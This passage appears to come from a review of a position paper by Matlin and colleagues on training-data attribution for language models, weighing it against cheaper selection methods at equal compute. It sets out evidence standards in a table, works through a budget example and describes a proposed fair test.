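Matlin and colleagues accept that attribution has to be worth the resources it takes, and set out what would count as success. They first distinguish data's past contribution to a model from its future value. Suppose 1,000 pages of worked algebra have taught a model nearly everything such pages can teach. Those pages were highly influential, but another 1,000 would add little. Physics problems that require algebra may have been useless at the start of training but become useful once the model can solve equations.

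They therefore define the value of a change to the data as its effect on a chosen measure, given the model's current parameters, the current mixture and the remaining training budget. The same documents can have a high value at one point in training and almost none at another. This premise is hard to dispute, and shifts in influence during the training of Pythia models support it.

Their next premise is that familiar signs of quality often fail to predict usefulness. Attribution would add little if quality filters were always right. But filtering a limited pool of web text leaves fewer documents, so a long training run has to repeat them. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered text eventually produced better results than filtered text, once the model had seen the filtered text too many times.

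A ranking of documents is useful only for the corpus and model it describes, so Matlin and colleagues want attribution to identify reusable properties of helpful text, such as a particular structure or kind of dialogue. This depends on finding the right property, but the same high scores might reflect a document's topic, source, layout or wording. The table summarises the evidence Matlin and colleagues require for different claims.

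| Question | Relevant evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated target and change in the data | Whether the data would be useful later |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the documents, with competing explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that a reader sees |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Predictions checked against evidence not used to make them | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect |
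| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internal workings | Which data to choose next |

By this standard, IF-GUIDE's success in reducing toxic language answers the fourth question for one corpus. Its test on larger models reused the tokens selected from the same text with a small model. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method found a property that would also identify harmful text in a new corpus, or whether it would beat a classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to calculate influence is counted.

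The main requirement is that attribution beat selection methods that need fewer resources, with the same total budget for each. Matlin and colleagues would count the compute for indexing and scoring documents, for trial runs and for the final training, and would also limit the time people spend inspecting documents. The competing methods could use the compute they save to train on more text or test different mixtures.

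Suppose the total budget is 100 units and finding a useful property takes 20 of them. That leaves 80 units for the final run, so each must achieve as much as 1.25 units in a competing run to match it. If developers reuse the property in five runs of 100 units each, the search takes four units per run, and an improvement of about 4% per unit is enough. The argument for attribution is therefore much stronger if the properties it finds remain useful for later models, which nobody has yet shown.

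Matlin and colleagues give an example of a fair test. They would look for the property in 10 billion tokens of text and try it on a separate 20 billion. They would evaluate with different task formats from those used for attribution, to avoid rewarding text that only teaches a format. They would also set limits in advance on any loss in related abilities, safety and general language modelling.

They state that their position fails if properties found through attribution do not beat classifiers or selection by perplexity on new text at equal total compute. They report no experiments. The comparison by Jiao and colleagues is discouraging because a classifier matched or beat methods that required more compute. However, that comparison tested rankings of individual documents rather than reusable properties.

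One failed trial would not be enough to reject the approach, because either the proposed property or the influence estimates that suggested it could be wrong. Matlin and colleagues would retrain small models to find out which. Repeated failures across several corpora would be a strong reason to abandon the approach if small-scale retraining had confirmed the estimates. A success would be useful to developers but would not confirm the attribution behind it, because an inaccurate ranking can still lead someone to notice a kind of text that helps the next model.
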